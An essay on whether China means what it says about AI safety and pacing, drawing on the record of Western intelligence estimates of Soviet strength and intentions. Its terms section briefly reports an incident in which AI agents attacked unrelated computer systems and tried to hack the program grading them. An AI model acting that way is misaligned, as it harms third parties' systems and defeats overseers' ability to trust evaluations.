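# Reading Chinese Intentions on AI Safety: What the Western Record on the Soviet Union Teaches

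## What is being judged, and what hangs on the answer?

Researchers and officials outside China have tried for several years to work out whether Chinese leaders, companies and scientists mean what they say about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. American policy depends on the answer because people in American debates on AI often argue that the United States cannot slow its AI development unless China does, that China will not, and that the United States therefore cannot. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) set out the argument in almost this form in *How China Thinks About AI*, after hearing it often in conversations about AI safety.

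Politicians and executives usually put it more briefly. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI development because "China will overlap us" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). In August, Fortune (2026) had quoted David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", opposing a federal AI regulator partly on the ground that China "will not adopt the same constraints". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees with Sacks about regulation, but in a 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk he called the worry that China would jump ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct".

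The argument joins two different claims. One, that the United States cannot slow down alone, is mostly about capability, meaning how far behind Chinese developers are and how much a lead is worth. Amodei's later proposal for slowing down relies on this point. He expects tighter controls on chips and models to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a passage that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted with disapproval in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A wide enough lead would leave some room to slow down without China.

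The claim that China will not slow down is about its intentions, so counting chips cannot settle it. It is also the claim that people make with the least preparation. Thompson had lost count of the clever people in the AI industry who told him "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended a strategy that depends on knowing what China will do. He does not claim to be an expert either, and the dozen experts he questioned over two weeks disagreed with one another.

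### The terms

*AI safety* means the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because they malfunction, because people misuse them, or because they pursue goals that nobody gave them. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label passes to new models every few months. *Loss of control*, the most serious of the feared harms, is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A small early sign of it came in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives that incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Chinese writers use a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, which complicates any comparison.

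A state's *capability* is what it is able to do, and its *intention* is what it means to do and under which conditions. Capability can be judged from physical evidence such as data centres, power lines and published models. Evidence of intention comes from speeches, regulations and budgets, most of which fit more than one explanation, and a leadership can change its mind in a week without any change to its data centres. People can easily drop the conditions when they repeat a forecast. In the 2025 interview Amodei expected both countries to keep pushing the technology forward "absent very strong evidence of danger". Shortening this to a forecast that China will not slow down leaves out the possibility that it would do so once such evidence appeared.

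### Four questions inside one

The question "Is China serious about AI safety?" combines at least four separate ones, and a correct answer to one can mislead readers about the others.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that strengthens a huge number of industries. He said Americans fit every safety incident into a story about approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, though definitions vary), while China's leaders weigh new evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching. Sheehan's account describes what China's leaders expect AI to become, but not how much they fear it. A leader can doubt that AGI is near and still worry about losing control of AI systems, or can believe in AGI and be careless.

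Analysts are trying to judge what China's leaders will order. Fear of AI is not enough to make leaders restrict it, because growth, employment and rivalry with the United States weigh against restriction. Leaders could also restrict AI without sharing the fears of Western safety researchers. Amodei suggested in December 2026 that China might limit its own development because AI threatens the Chinese Communist Party, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). A Party that restrained AI to protect its own rule would still be slowing down, and an analyst who looked only for Western-style safety language would miss it.

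One question is what agencies and companies will actually do. The party-state (the Party and the government, army and other bodies it directs) is large, and its parts have different interests. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most observers believe, and that their laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Individual engineers have their own reasons to carry on. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the same argument about rival companies that Americans make about China. He wrote that if he slacked off or obstructed training, other companies' models would develop anyway and end his career just the same (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

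The central question in the American argument is what China would accept in an agreement, and evidence about the other three questions does little to answer it. Sheehan accepts that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. A government in that position keeps building whether or not it would sign a verifiable deal, so its building is very weak evidence about its willingness to sign. Hostile words are weak evidence for the same reason. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described Amodei's September 2026 essay as proof of American "technological hegemony". The ministry was responding to a plan that included cutting off China's chips, and nobody had offered China equal terms.

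In his December remarks, Amodei put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low" but thought it more realistic that China would limit its own AI under outside pressure and for its own reasons. The claim that "China won't slow down" leaves out this difference between joining an agreement and showing restraint.

Others think the terms of an agreement are worth exploring now. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss the subject in their official AI dialogue. The think tank IFP recommended in August 2026 that Washington use the same channel to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity for international pacing.

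### Who does the judging

The outside analysts include intelligence agencies, which can draw on secret sources but publish little. Think tanks such as Carnegie and Peterson, and academic groups such as the Oxford China Policy Lab, work mainly from documents and interviews, and newsletters carry their findings to readers in government and industry. AI laboratories have joined them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, faulted the Biden administration for not acting decisively enough to keep America's lead in AI. In May 2026, Anthropic published scenarios for the United States and China in 2028.

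AI laboratories know the technology better than any think tank, but they also compete with Chinese companies while assessing the Chinese government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this objection to Amodei's proposals in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper with its own interest in the question. The laboratories' critics are not wholly detached either. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a long attack on the industry's use of China, discloses that the publication's main funder has close links with Anthropic. These interests do not make a reading wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence that a disinterested reader would interpret the same way.

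Western analysts faced a similar task with the Soviet Union. *Sovietology* was the Western study of that country, in universities and in government, from the 1940s to 1991. Its best-known technique, *Kremlinology*, was to infer what a closed leadership was doing from small public signs, such as a changed phrase in an editorial, the order in which leaders stood at a parade, or a name missing from a list.

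American Sovietology began with few experts. In the 1920s Samuel Harper, one of the few Americans who studied Russia for a living, described his colleagues as "freaks and nuts" and counted himself among them. According to ChinaTalk's *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*, an interview with the historian David Engerman, the US government employed two dozen experts on the Soviet Union in 1946, and the CIA had 12 Russian speakers in 1948. Much of the early expertise came from work done during the Second World War. Economists at the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner, had tried to estimate how much American aid the Soviet economy could absorb, and after 1945 economists did the same kind of work to estimate how much the Soviet Union could spend on arms.

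At first, government research money went almost entirely to Harvard and Columbia. Scholars there had to persuade overeager postal inspectors to let issues of *Pravda* through. The field's founders steered Russian émigrés away from political subjects because they doubted that émigrés could be objective. When the historian Nicholas Riasanovsky arrived at Berkeley in 1955, his department chair told him that he had voted against his appointment for that reason. The *Current Digest of the Soviet Press*, a translation service, let people who didn't know Russian read the Soviet newspapers and gave specialists an index to them.

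The large expansion followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for graduate students in foreign languages and for centres of area studies at universities such as Indiana and Michigan. University enrolments in foreign languages doubled between 1958 and 1962. The growth did not last. Around 1967 the Ford Foundation moved its money elsewhere, and because of the Vietnam War, professors no longer moved easily between universities and government.

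Engerman thinks the field got the Soviet economy roughly right, and that its worst embarrassment was failing to foresee the Soviet collapse. The historian Chris Miller, one of his interviewers, pointed out that by the 1970s the specialists no longer expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one, yet Paul Samuelson kept predicting it in his economics textbook, with a later date every few years. Engerman explained that the specialists had become so expert that they could no longer talk to anyone else. This bears directly on Thompson's complaint, because building up expertise on China would not by itself get it to the people who say they are not China experts.

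### Two ways to be wrong

Analysts can see hostility, recklessness or goodwill that is not there. American policy has been prone to exaggerated fear before, as with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Transformer cites a smaller case from AI, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

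Too much fear of China would lead the United States to pass up an agreement that China might have kept, and both countries would then run risks of losing control of AI that neither had to run. Such fear can also do harm at home. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, campaigned by warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Fear can also help bring about what is feared. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed out that this line made things much harder for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Chinese commentators interpret American motives with equal confidence. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is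 not real conflict*, quoted experts who think that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse a moratorium share the aim of containing China.

If the United States trusted China too much, it would lose its lead and probably the safety gains too. Amodei thinks a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on alignment. If China pretended to join and carried on, Chinese developers would gain that time instead and take over the frontier. If Chorzempa is right, their laboratories would have been counting on the Americans to solve the hard safety problems. Anthropic's 2028 scenarios describe the political loss as an "authoritarian triumph". The size of the loss is disputed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that losing AI to China would end the contest for good, but Sheehan doubts that crossing some threshold of AI capability would give any country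 such a decisive advantage, and reports that nuclear security specialists doubt it too.

Whether the United States should sign an agreement with China to slow down AI development depends on the stakes as well as on Chinese intentions. Let *p* be the probability that China would keep the agreement, *G* the gain to the United States if it did, and *L* the loss if it cheated. Signing is better than making no agreement when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). Someone who thinks the loss would be three times the gain needs to be more than 75% confident that China would comply. If inspection would catch cheating early and cut the loss to a third of the gain, the threshold falls to 25%. Two people can read every Chinese document the same way, agree on *p*, and still disagree about the treaty, because one is more afraid of Chinese dominance and the other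 of losing control of AI.

By the same arithmetic, good verification can matter more than a better reading of Chinese intentions. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes the related point that the United States need not trust China, or slow its own AI, to have a national security interest in AI safety work with it. Opening talks requires even less than signing a treaty, since a government can do it without giving anything up. On those terms, Amodei is consistent when he calls the odds of a global pause "very low" and adds "but we should try".

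## How accurate were Western estimates of Soviet strength?

American intelligence agencies put their forecasts of Soviet strength in writing, with numbers and dates. They did this mainly in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), each of which gave the agencies' joint judgment on one question and let any agency that disagreed add a footnote. The CIA has since declassified many NIEs, so historians can compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, written for a 2001 conference at Princeton, makes this comparison in detail. Garthoff had worked on some of the estimates decades earlier, but he still criticizes them.

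### Bombers

In 1954 American air attachés in Moscow saw a new jet bomber that might have the range to reach the United States. The Americans named it the Bison. At an air show in July 1955 they counted 28. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union owned about twice as many as it had flown, and they estimated future production from the Moscow factory's floor space, which they took from German wartime photographs. They also assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that it improved at the same rate as American aircraft companies, and that in later years a second factory, which nobody had seen, would build the bomber too.

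Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as refuelling tankers.

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that explains why the projection was so hard to shift. Air Force analysts believed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, and American studies estimated that this would take about 500 bombers. Because the analysts judged Soviet capability by what they believed about Soviet intentions, a production estimate near 500 looked right to them and a much lower one looked like a mistake.

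Economists at the CIA found the error. They had no authority to analyse Soviet weapons, but they could ask for the bomber data because they estimated Soviet military spending. Edward Proctor's group looked at the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs and found that the last two digits ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never from 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory was making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force reasonably objected that the sample was small. The U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and its photographs of the aircraft plants supported the economists. By 1958 the "bomber gap" had disappeared from the estimates.

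### Missiles

Until the spring of 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which is roughly what happened. Then in August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik. By December the agencies were forecasting 100 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1959 and up to 500 for mid-1961, when the actual number was four.

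Kaplan found no solid evidence for the forecast of 500 missiles. In his account, analysts who had just given up a forecast of 500 bombers reused the number for missiles.

By the summer of 1958 American radar and listening posts had picked up only six Soviet ICBM tests, and a long pause followed. Air Force intelligence took the pause as a sign that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it in quantity. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought that Soviet engineers had run into trouble. The pause fitted both explanations equally well, so the agencies needed other evidence to decide between them.

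In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, tried to persuade CIA director Allen Dulles that the Soviets had carried out far more than six missile tests. A committee looked for the extra tests and found none. But in Convair's experience a company had to test a missile at least twenty times before relying on it, so the count of six tests and the forecast of 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960 could not both be right. Lanphier thought the count was wrong, but over the following months Dulles's staff came to doubt the forecast instead. By 1961 the agencies generally accepted that the pause in Soviet testing had been a sign of trouble. The first Soviet ICBM was bulky, its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one.

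Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow also asked what signs the Soviets would leave while building a large missile force. From what American contractors told them, Inlow estimated that 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any trace of such a workforce. The Air Force replied that American collectors had missed the evidence. Bird and Bird record that analysts from several agencies then reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam.

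To show that the missiles did not exist, the agencies needed pictures of nearly every place where they might be. The U-2 had not covered most of those places, and its flights over the country ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the Americans and the British, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing about his missiles. In June the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. In September, with much more of the country photographed, they cut this to between 10 and 25.

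### Khrushchev's troop figure

Khrushchev had contributed to the exaggeration. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a June paper. But in January 1960 he said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men and that he would cut them by a third. The NIE at the time put them at 4,325,000, not counting some 400,000 border and security troops.

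Some CIA analysts thought that Khrushchev might be telling the truth, and Dulles ordered a fresh count. The Army, Navy and Air Force each sent in figures for their Soviet counterparts, and the new total was even further from Khrushchev's than the old one. CIA analysts then pressed the services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. The Navy and the Air Force had counted ships and aircraft and paid little attention to the men. The Army had a sound count of Soviet divisions, about 175, but outside East Germany it had only weak evidence of how full they were. Moscow kept the divisions in East Germany relatively full, but across the whole army divisions averaged about half the manning that the Americans had assumed. In May 1960 the agencies, with all three services concurring, judged Khrushchev's figure "substantially correct".

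Khrushchev's claims were false about missiles but true about troops, so it would have been a mistake to believe or dismiss everything he said. The new count also revealed an older error in the American estimate of Soviet troop strength, which had stayed between 4 and 4.5 million men through the early and middle 1950s. Actual strength had risen from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952-53, then fallen back to around 4 million. The estimate was therefore far too low at first and too high later.

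### Why the numbers ran high

Garthoff blames thin information for much of the missile error. He also blames *worst-case estimating*, in which analysts report the most dangerous plausible possibility instead of the most likely one. Analysts defended this as prudent, reasoning that an underestimate might lead to defeat while an overestimate would only make the United States spend too much on defence. Nobody directly asked policymakers which kind of estimate they wanted. The analysts also treated the Soviet threat as fixed, although Soviet planners watched American forces and an inflated estimate could set off an American build-up that the Soviet Union then responded to.

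Adding up worst-case forecasts for individual weapons also overstates the total. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that the annual forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces had been too high since the mid-1970s. Each weapon programme looked reasonable on its own, but the Soviet Union would have needed an improbable jump in spending to carry out all of them. Suppose that ten programmes each have an independent one-in-five chance of reaching their full size. The chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. The analysts could not tell which programmes Moscow would trim, so the forecasts stayed as they were. In 1986 Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, proposed adding a footnote to the NIE to warn readers, but the proposal failed.

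The Air Force also had a financial reason to make high estimates of Soviet strength. A large Soviet bomber or missile force was its best argument for a large force of its own, and Kaplan describes its intelligence officers as under constant pressure to report one. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bombers, went further and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs of empty fields could not refute.

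The Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget, and they forecast far fewer Soviet missiles. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 ICBMs in mid-1961 and 200 in mid-1963. The Air Force expected 640 on launchers by mid-1963, when the true number was 91. The Army and the Navy came closest, but few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because their budget motive was obvious. The Navy also had a poor record, as its head of intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

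### What the estimates missed

Three years after the missile gap closed, the agencies had gone from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1970, while the Air Force, which usually gave higher estimates, forecast 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371. The estimates of 1965 and 1966 were also far too low. Budget interests cannot explain this error, since the Air Force made it too. The agencies had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States had the same aim and had already opted for more than 1,000.

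The agencies also underestimated the weapons that threatened Europe and Asia. In the mid-1950s they expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviet Union would need 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. American analysts regarded these regions as peripheral and assumed that Soviet planners did too, an example of what later writers call mirror imaging.

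The low forecasts of the 1960s made the actual growth of Soviet forces more alarming. By 1976 an outside panel of critics, Team B, was accusing the CIA of complacency. In 1978 the agencies estimated that Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to destroy the American Minuteman missiles in their silos by 1980 or 1981. They had overestimated that accuracy, and by the mid-1980s they had moved the date to the early 1990s. A 1989 CIA review of 17 new or modernised Soviet weapons found that the estimates had overstated the initial deployment of ten and understated that of one.

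### The economy

The Soviet government published few economic statistics, and those were flawed, so the CIA made its own. James Noren, who used the method as a CIA economist, describes it in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. Analysts searched Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers for figures, estimated the output of each sector, and combined the sectors into gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country produces. For comparisons with the United States, they converted roubles into dollars at rates that reflected what each currency could buy. A bias in the data that stayed the same from year to year largely cancelled out of the growth estimates, but not out of comparisons of size, which depended on what Soviet goods were worth beside American ones.

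The CIA did better on growth. In 1954 it projected that Soviet GNP would rise by 4.2% or 5.2% a year until 1975, depending on how much the leadership invested, and in 1982 it estimated that the actual rate had been 5.1%. Both figures come from the CIA, so their agreement is only a weak check on the projection. In the late 1950s Dulles warned that Soviet industry might keep growing at 8% or 9% a year for another decade. Early in 1964 the CIA reported that the whole economy had grown by only 2.5% in 1963, and President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to Europe to tell the allies.

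Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) shows that by 1966 leading specialists were calling the Soviet economic slowdown well known. CIA estimates of growth kept falling through the 1970s. In 1982 the agency forecast average growth of 1.4% a year for the 1980s, which Haines and Leggett describe in *Watching the Bear*, the Princeton conference volume, as close to the outcome. The agency was sometimes too pessimistic, as in 1977, when it underestimated Soviet oil reserves and failed to foresee that Moscow would rush workers and equipment to the Siberian fields in the middle of a five-year plan.

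Critics accused the CIA of a much larger error about the size of the Soviet economy. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the agency, said it had believed the economy to be about three times its true size. In 1984 the CIA put Soviet GNP at 55% of the American figure, so on Moynihan's account the true share was under a fifth. Trachtenberg thinks that the CIA's figure was probably too high but that the evidence for an error that large is weak. He argues that a country that poor could never have built the Soviet armed forces. According to the CIA's own account, outside economists who reviewed its work for a House committee in 1991 criticised the scale it used to compare the two economies but called most of its reporting on Soviet growth between 1979 and 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely".

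Even the better growth figures were more precise than the data could support. *The CIA Vindicated* (Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson, The National Interest, 1995) defends the CIA's record but faults it for trying to settle whether growth was 2.0% or 2.5% in an economy without real prices. Henry Rowen, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the early 1980s, had urged analysts to look at other signs of trouble, such as shortages. He also pointed out that shoddy goods nobody bought still counted towards GNP.

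The CIA had more trouble estimating defence spending. It counted Soviet weapons and soldiers and worked out what they would cost, first in dollars and then in roubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled the rouble estimate, which raised defence's estimated share of Soviet output from 6-8% to 11-13%. Its analysts had learned that Soviet factories needed more resources to make each weapon, not that there were more weapons. The new figure implied that the economy was under greater strain, but the sudden change damaged the CIA's credibility in Congress and the administration.

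The agencies also overestimated how fast Soviet defence spending was growing. From 1976 they reported growth of 4% to 5% a year, and officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan used the figure to argue for larger American defence budgets. In 1982 CIA analysts found that the true rate since 1976 had been about 2%, with no growth in weapons purchases, and they told Congress in 1983. Officials stopped mentioning the "spending gap", and Garthoff notes that nobody announced that it had ended.

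The CIA later put the defence share of GNP at 15% to 17%, and Garthoff thinks this was still too low. Soviet planners set prices arbitrarily, so even the leadership did not know the true share, and historians cannot find it in the Soviet archives. Overestimating GNP would by itself make the estimated share too low. If real output was a quarter smaller than the CIA believed, spending that the CIA put at 15% of GNP was actually 20%.

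### The collapse

Others shared Engerman's view that the specialists had failed over the Soviet collapse. Moynihan claimed to have seen by 1979 that Soviet growth was ending and the society was sick, while the CIA "kept reporting that the economy was soaring". The historian Martin Malia blamed Western economists for dismissing the darker views of émigrés such as Igor Birman.

Moynihan's description of the CIA's reports is wrong. Trachtenberg answers it partly with newspaper headlines, including one from 1977 on a CIA forecast of a Soviet slowdown and one from 1983 that read "C.I.A. Sees Stagnation in Soviet". But forecasting stagnation did not mean forecasting collapse, since poor countries with stagnant economies can last for decades. Growth of 1.4% a year gave no particular reason to expect the Soviet state to disappear.

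The CIA's defenders can also cite some of its political analysis. Douglas Garthoff, a former CIA official, reviewed that analysis for the Princeton conference, and Haines and Leggett summarise his findings. In March 1990 the agency judged that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had to choose between moving faster towards democracy and economic reform and retreating from both. It warned that instability might get worse. Douglas Garthoff concedes that the agency never predicted that Gorbachev would fall, or exactly when, but thinks that it took the dangers he faced seriously and recorded them in time.

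The agencies' joint estimates were slower. On 8 August 1991, eleven days before the attempted coup against Gorbachev, they forecast that the Soviet Union would keep modernising powerful nuclear forces for another decade, "barring a collapse of central authority or the economy". Raymond Garthoff does not blame the agencies for expecting the union to stay largely intact, but he asks why they offered no alternative projection, given the state of the country. In September, after the coup failed, CIA analysts considered three ways the union might break up, the most drastic of which left Russia on its own.

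### Which way the errors ran

| Subject | Estimate | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy bombers (1955-57) | 700-800 | 150 at most, plus about 50 tankers | Too high |
| Medium bombers (1954-57) | about 700 | over 1,400 by 1960 | Too low |
| ICBMs in mid-1961 (1957) | up to 500 | 4 | Too high |
| Armed forces (1958) | 4,325,000 | 3,624,000 | Too high |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers (1960) | 250 | 709 | Too low |
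| ICBMs in mid-1970 (1964) | 400-700 | 1,371 | Too low |
| Yearly growth of defence spending (from 1976) | 4-5% | about 2% | Too high |
| Soviet GNP as a share of American (1984) | 55% | probably less | Too high |
| Defence as a share of GNP (1980s) | 15-17% | more, by an unknown amount | Too low |

Some of the errors in the table mattered more than others. Underestimating the share of the economy devoted to defence made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, because it hid the strain on the economy. The underestimates of bombers and missiles aimed at Europe and Asia drew little attention in Washington, while the overestimates of weapons that could reach America influenced public opinion and budgets. Garthoff concludes that the agencies generally overstated the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War, with the ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968 as the main exception.

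He also separates counting from forecasting. From the early 1960s, the agencies used satellites to count existing Soviet forces fairly accurately. Most of the later errors were in the forecasts, which depended on what Soviet leaders would decide to build.

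## How well did the West read Soviet intentions?

Forecasts of Soviet forces depended on what analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted, and in the 1970s American officials argued over that question. By 1973 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles and bombers than the United States, although it had fewer warheads. Officials disagreed about whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. Hardly anyone in Washington thought Moscow wanted one, but leaders who believed they could win might take bigger risks in a crisis.

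The intelligence agencies had changed their view of Soviet intentions before. In December 1950, during the Korean War, they could not rule out that Moscow had already decided on a general war. By February 1960 they judged that the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to deter attack. The Air Force dissented, and kept dissenting from most such estimates for thirty years. Garthoff finds that these shifts owed more to world politics than to specific intelligence about Soviet plans.

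In December 1976 the U.S. intelligence agencies split three ways over whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. The CIA's drafters wrote that the Soviet Union was trying to come out of any nuclear war better placed than the United States, but did not say whether Soviet leaders thought this realistic. State Department analysts doubted that Soviet leaders saw winning or surviving such a war as a practical aim. The military services thought Soviet leaders did, and that they hoped to keep enough in reserve to dominate the postwar world.

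### Team B

Some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, found the estimates too complacent. They proposed that a second group write a rival estimate from the same secret data. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did, among them Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

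Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) accused the CIA of mirror imaging. It said the CIA relied on what satellites and radar could measure, neglected the writings of Soviet officers and Party theorists, and filled the gap with American ideas. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the CIA supposed that Soviet leaders did too. But Soviet doctrine treated deterring a war and being able to fight one as parts of the same policy. From this doctrine and the size of the Soviet programmes, Team B inferred that the leadership seemed to have concluded "that nuclear war could be fought and won". It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

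Team B hedged the claim with "seems". Pipes was blunter in his own writing of the time, arguing that the Soviets believed the better prepared country could win a nuclear war and survive as a working society. The last step in the argument is weak because military doctrine and weapons show what a general staff is preparing for, and a general staff may prepare to fight a war it does not expect to win.

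Many of the group's more specific warnings were wrong. According to Garthoff, it expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the true number was 235. It feared that Moscow would field a mobile missile defence and turn its medium-range SS-20 missiles into intercontinental ones, and neither happened. It saw no sign that the economy would hold back the build-up, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. When American intelligence found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, the group treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

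Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, defended the exercise at the Princeton conference where Garthoff presented this criticism. He conceded some of the projections were wrong but thought the exercise had forced analysts to consider that Soviet leaders might value nuclear superiority and be willing to pay heavily for it. Soviet officials later said much the same about their leaders.

### Asking the other side

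After the Cold War, Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, asked former Soviet officials the disputed questions, which they had been in a position to answer. John Hines, who had worked in Washington as an analyst of the Soviet Union, led the interviews for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, and also used them for a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) first published the Pentagon version in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

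The thesis includes interviews with 22 Soviet and seven American officials and analysts. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, gave two interviews, the second six months before he killed himself in 1991. General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's three-volume guide to strategy, talked to Hines repeatedly between 1990 and 1994. Iurii Mozzhorin had run the main missile research institute for thirty years. Vitalii Kataev had advised the head of the Central Committee's defence industry department, and Vitalii Tsygichko had modelled nuclear war in Europe for military intelligence. Hines also interviewed former American officials, including the defence secretaries James Schlesinger and Harold Brown.

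Hines asked his Soviet subjects the same questions where he could, and interviewed them separately so that they would not settle on a common story. Early on, many were afraid to be alone with a foreigner and came in groups, so he chatted politely and made individual appointments for later. Some took three or four years to talk freely. He also compared their answers with secret Soviet material from the time, including issues of the General Staff's journal *Military Thought* and lectures that an Afghan colonel had copied out at the General Staff academy between 1973 and 1975. These texts are a useful check because Soviet officers wrote them for one another, and the interviews largely agreed with them.

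### What Soviet leaders expected from a nuclear war

The witnesses contradicted Pipes on his main point. Mozzhorin recalled that in June 1968 his institute told the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In 1972 the leadership attended an exercise that simulated an American first strike that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of industry. According to Danilevich, when officers gave Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, a button to launch the response, he turned pale, his hand shook, and he repeatedly asked Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?" Danilevich said the political leadership never again took part in a nuclear exercise, at least up to 1990.

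Soviet officials shared such findings with only a small circle. They never circulated the 1972 study, and Danilevich told Hines that later models assumed more warheads would fail, to make the results look more bearable. Tsygichko said that ideology required an official belief that victory was possible. This partly explains how Team B went wrong. Team B was right that the CIA should read Soviet doctrine, but the Soviet authorities had kept the prospect of victory in that doctrine partly for morale, and the few people who had seen the calculations did not believe victory was possible.

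Almost all the Soviet witnesses said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Some of their reasons were good, such as NATO's refusal to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons and, in the 1980s, new American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet command posts with little warning. Burr and Savranskaya point out that American war plans included an option to strike first if the United States had unmistakable warning of a Soviet attack.

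Another reason was that the General Staff mistakenly inferred aggressive intent from equipment, as Team B did. Satellite photographs showed American missile silos that looked poorly protected and stood close together. Soviet tests had suggested that such silos would not survive an attack, and the General Staff assumed that American scientists had learned the same from their own tests. It concluded that the Americans did not expect their missiles to have to survive a Soviet strike, and so must mean to fire first. For the next two decades Soviet officials routinely called these missiles "first-strike weapons".

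### Superiority and preemption

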